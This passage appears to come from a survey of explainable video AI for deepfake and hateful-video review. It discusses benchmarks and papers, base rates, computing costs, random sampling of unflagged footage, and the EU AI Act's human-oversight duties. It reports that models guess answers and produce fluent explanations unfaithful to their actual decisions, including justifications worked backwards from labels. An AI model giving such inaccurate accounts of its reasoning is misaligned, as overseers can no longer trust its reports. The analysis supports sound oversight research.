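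Suppose someone runs the same detector on an archive where only one second in a thousand is forged. For every 100 forged seconds there are 99,900 real ones. If the detector still flags 70% of the forged footage and 3.3% of the real footage, it flags 70 forged seconds and about 3,300 real ones, so only about 2% of what the reviewers watch is forged. They will need explanations that let them dismiss false alarms quickly, and may well become careless after dismissing dozens in a row.

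### Evidence with a time and a place

In *Seeing Is Believing*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that vision-language models tend to guess when they answer questions about hour-long videos, and that tests which score only the final answer can't detect this. Their benchmark, EV²-Bench, requires models to support their answers by identifying where in the frame and when in the video the visual evidence appears.

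Suppose someone asks whether a guard locked a door during a night shift. A model could answer "yes" because guards usually do. If it must also give a time and a position in the picture, the user can check that part of the video. If the guard were just walking past the door at that moment, the user would see that the model had guessed.

If the moment does show the guard locking the door, the user has verified the answer, but not how the model reached it. The model could have guessed and then found a supporting moment. This matters to an engineer who wants to know whether the model will be right about the next recording, but not to someone who only wants to know about the door.

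Wei and colleagues also present DynamicSelect, which makes long videos practical to process by compressing their tokens and is designed to keep the important ones. This creates the same risk as MSLoc's first stage, because the model's explanation can't include evidence that the compression removed.

*CReLeRI* (Pérez, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that divides a continuous video into segments and labels all of them. It starts a new segment wherever the camera shot or the action changes. A video-language model then describes what each tracked person or object is doing, and a language model extracts from these descriptions the actions and the things involved, such as "cut" with "knife" and "orange".

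Other models find and outline these objects and estimate their distance from the camera. CReLeRI keeps only objects that are in physical contact. Users see a coloured timeline and can click on a segment to play it with the objects outlined and the points of contact highlighted in yellow. In the cooking experiments, segment bars seemed to help mainly with navigation, so this timeline could be useful even if the outlines add little.

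The contact rule removes some invented actions. If the description mentions cutting an orange but the knife never touches one, the rule drops the orange from the explanation. But it would also drop details a security guard would want, such as the target when one person points a weapon at another.

The outlines don't show what the video-language model relied on either, since separate models add them after it has described the action. They confirm that a knife and an orange are there and touching. Pérez and colleagues published the system as a demonstration, without accuracy figures or a user study, so it isn't known how often the labels or outlines are wrong.

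### Explanations in words

Written explanations are attractive for long videos because they are quick to read and need no training to understand. However, they can be fluent yet unfaithful to how the classifier reached its decision. *Decoding Multimodal Cues* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a paper on hateful videos, provides unusually direct evidence of this.

The researchers added explanations to 3,075 videos, averaging about 2.4 minutes each, from two existing datasets. To teach a model to tell good reasoning from bad, they also needed wrong explanations, which they got by giving Qwen2.5-VL, a video-language model, incorrect labels and asking it to justify them. Qwen2.5-VL couldn't do this coherently for clear-cut videos, which the researchers left out, but it could for harder ones. A coherent explanation is therefore weak evidence that a label is right, especially in borderline cases,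 where a moderator most needs help.

With the full training method, a smaller Qwen model reached 90.4% accuracy on one dataset and 91.8% on the other, compared with 86.7% and 89.5% after ordinary training on the labels. People rated its explanations 4.22 out of 5 for persuasiveness on average, compared with 3.66 for the original model's. They also rated informativeness, readability and soundness, but none of these ratings tests whether the model used the evidence it cited.

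Under the published instructions, the model gives its prediction first and its explanation second. A language model produces text from left to right, so the words in a particular explanation can't have influenced the label that came before them. Training on explanations may still have improved the model's predictions, and the reported results were worse when the model gave only a label.

Some of the evidence an explanation cites may not come from the video. During testing, the model also received a caption and a list of possibly harmful elements from GPT-4o-mini, and 84% of this information agreed well with the human annotations. If the list wrongly includes a gun, the explanation may mention a gun that isn't in the video. An explanation that quotes a line from a song is easier to check than one that refers to "derogatory language", and a time stamp would make it easier still.

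### Comparing a text with what people wrote

For *ExDDV* (Hondru, Hogea and colleagues, 2025), two people watched deepfake videos, described the flaws and clicked on each flaw. The dataset contains 4,369 fake videos and 1,000 real ones. The annotators could play the original next to the fake, which a moderator normally can't do.

The researchers scored each model's text by its similarity in meaning to the human description, where 1 is a perfect match. Pairs of human descriptions of the same video averaged 0.62. The best model, a version of BLIP-2 trained on the dataset, scored 0.55. LLaVA, another vision-language model, scored 0.39 before training on the dataset and 0.45 after. That gain is small, given that the untrained version's output often described the video without indicating whether it was real. In one example, a trained version of LLaVA described the face in a real video as blurred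 and distorted.

In a stricter approach, a separate network learned from the clicks to predict where a person would click, and software then blacked out everything more than 75 pixels from that point before the language model received the frame. BLIP-2's score rose from 0.45 to 0.55. More importantly, the masking limits which parts of the frame a description can depend on. If the hair is hidden, a description of the mouth can't depend on it, although the model could still write "the mouth is distorted" because that is common in deepfakes.

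People don't always agree on where the evidence is. When the two annotators marked the same videos, only 54% of their clicks matched within two seconds and a 75-pixel window. A model that marks a different spot from the annotator may therefore have found a different flaw.

### Testing whether the text carries the evidence

*EDVD-LLaMA* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses facial measurements to try to keep a language model's text close to the video. Software locates points on the face in each frame and calculates how they move. A language model writes an explanation from these measurements and from video features. A language model then gives a verdict based on the explanation and the video features.

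The explanation can influence the verdict because it comes first. But the second step also has the video features, so it could reach a verdict without using the explanation. Sun and colleagues call the measurements "hard constraints", but giving a language model numbers doesn't force it to use them correctly. An engineer could change the measurements to see whether the explanation changes, then swap in an explanation from another video to see whether the verdict changes.

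*Multi-Agent Forensic Reasoning for Generalizable Deepfake Video Detection* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the text from the verdict more clearly. Four copies of a video-language model each write a report on one aspect of a video: texture, lighting, motion or physical plausibility. A fifth copy, the judge, gives the verdict. The researchers trained one judge to use only the reports and another to use the reports and the video. The test set contained 5,716 real videos and 1,920 fakes from 20 generators absent from the training data.

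| The judge receives | Fake videos labelled fake | Real videos labelled fake | Average accuracy on real and fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 65.0% | 30% | 67.4% |
| Reports and video | 81.8% | 42% | 69.9% |

The false alarm rates in the third column are calculated from the published recall and F1 scores. Guessing would give an average accuracy of 50%, so the reports clearly contain information about whether a video is fake. Adding the video improves the average by only 2.5 points. It also makes the judge more likely to label any video fake, so the judge catches more fakes but mislabels more real videos.

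This is a much better test than asking people whether the reports sound convincing, but it shows that the text contains useful information, not that its plain meaning is accurate. When the researchers trained the models that write the reports but not the judge, the judge labelled 99.6% of the fake videos as fake, along with, by the same calculation, about 98% of the real ones. To an untrained reader, the reports on real videos also seem to describe defects. The trained judge may have learned to tell real videos from fake ones by subtle differences in the reports' wording that a human moderator has not been trained to use, much as a concept bottleneck can exploit small differences in its concept scores.

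The training data make this more likely. A text-only language model wrote the training reports by combining observations from several other models. It was given the correct label but not the video. For the final explanations, if all the other models had given the wrong verdict, it worked backwards from the label to a justification.

The judge with the video may also need very little of the text. In an earlier stage of training, its average accuracy was 66.9% with the texture report alone and 67.0% with all four reports. A final explanation that cites lighting, motion and physics might therefore suggest that the verdict depends on more evidence than it does. Without the video, the other three reports made more difference, raising accuracy from 58.4% with texture alone to 63.6% with all four.

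Zou and colleagues also had two language models grade the explanations from 1 to 10. The graders received the correct answer and a reference explanation but not the video, so they couldn't check whether a described detail, such as waxy skin, was really there. One grader gave MiMo-V2.5, a general video-language model, 6.84 for real videos and 2.00 for fakes. MiMo-V2.5 recognised only 15% of the fakes in the full test, so the grades probably reflect its habit of answering "real" more than the quality of its observations. Training the judge further with the video raised its average accuracy from 67.0% to 69.9% but lowered the same grader's score for its explanations from 6.37 to 5.95.

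TASLE would allow a more direct test, similar to Han and Kim's on heart ultrasound, because its developers have the original footage for every forgery. If the explanation for a forged segment refers to an unnatural hand, an engineer could restore the original hand in one copy and a control area of the same size in another, then compare how far the detector's confidence falls in each.

### The cost of explaining an hour

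Researchers can test the explanations from perturbation methods more directly, but these methods take much longer. The two-mask method for kitchen videos takes 11.7 seconds per clip. An hour of video contains 1,800 two-second clips, so explaining all of them one after another takes 1,800 × 11.7 = 21,060 seconds, or about 5.9 hours.

Backward selection, which tests every remaining frame before each removal, is slower still. A full ranking of n frames takes about

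n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1) / 2

runs of the model. At one frame every two seconds, an hour contains 1,800 frames and requires about 1.6 million runs. At a tenth of a second per run, this would take 45 hours, assuming that the model could process 1,800 frames at once.

| Method | Time for one hour of video | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Two masks | 5.9 hours | 11.7 seconds per two-second clip |
| Backward selection | 45 hours | 1.6 million runs at an assumed 0.1 seconds |
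| CReLeRI | 30 hours | 30 minutes for one minute of video, on ten A100 processors |
| MSLoc | 1.5 minutes | 12 minutes for 8.1 hours of test videos, on eight H100 processors |

The hardware differs, so the table gives only a rough comparison. Processing several clips at once would also speed up the two-mask method. But MSLoc is much faster mainly because it explains only the segments its first stage flags.

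Running a fast search before a slower explanation method would keep the computing time manageable. The two-mask method would take about 5,850 hours to process 1,000 hours of video. If a fast detector first selected 500 segments of 20 seconds each, the method would take about 16 hours, but only because it would leave the rest of the footage unexplained.

### A hypothetical review of 1,000 hours

Suppose an archive contains 1,000 hours of video, divided into 180,000 segments of 20 seconds. A detector flags 500 segments as forged and explains each decision. Reviewers watch all 500, which takes about 2.8 hours, and find that 400 are forged.

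They now know that the detector's precision is 80%. They don't know how many forgeries are in the 179,500 segments that it didn't flag, and they can't learn this from the 500 explanations. To find out, they have to watch some of the unflagged footage.

Suppose they choose 300 unflagged segments at random, watch them in 1.7 hours and find no forgeries. If 1% of the unflagged segments were forged, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. They can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 1%. In general, the upper limit p after n checks without a miss is about

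p ≈ 3 / n

One per cent sounds reassuring, but 1% of 179,500 is about 1,800 segments. The detector might have found only 400 of 2,200 forgeries, or 18%. Larger samples give better limits, but the viewing time soon adds up:

| Unflagged segments watched, with no forgery found | Viewing time | Forgeries that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.7 hours | About 1,800 |
| 3,000 | 17 hours | About 180 |
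| 30,000 | 167 hours | Fewer than 20 |

These limits assume that the reviewers recognise every forgery they see. If they notice only half, the limit after 300 segments doubles to 2%, or about 3,600 forged segments. Reviewers may well miss good deepfakes, since even the ExDDV annotators sometimes needed the original video to find a flaw. Mixing known forgeries into the sample would show how many the reviewers catch.

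The sample also has to be random. Reviewers may find more forgeries by watching segments that the detector almost flagged, but this can't put an upper limit on how many it missed in the whole archive, because the detector may have given its worst misses very low scores.

### What EU law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor how it works, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

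These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. The listed uses include helping the police evaluate the reliability of evidence, so a tool used in a criminal investigation to look for forged video segments would probably count. A social media company's filter for hateful videos isn't obviously on the list.

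Article 14's duty to help overseers understand a system's limits is hard to reconcile with an interface that shows only flagged segments, even though the article prescribes no particular kind of explanation and doesn't require overseers to watch every video. Such an interface lets overseers reverse false alarms but hides the forgeries the system missed. A provider could address this by adding a random sample of unflagged segments to the review queue and reporting how many forgeries overseers find in it.
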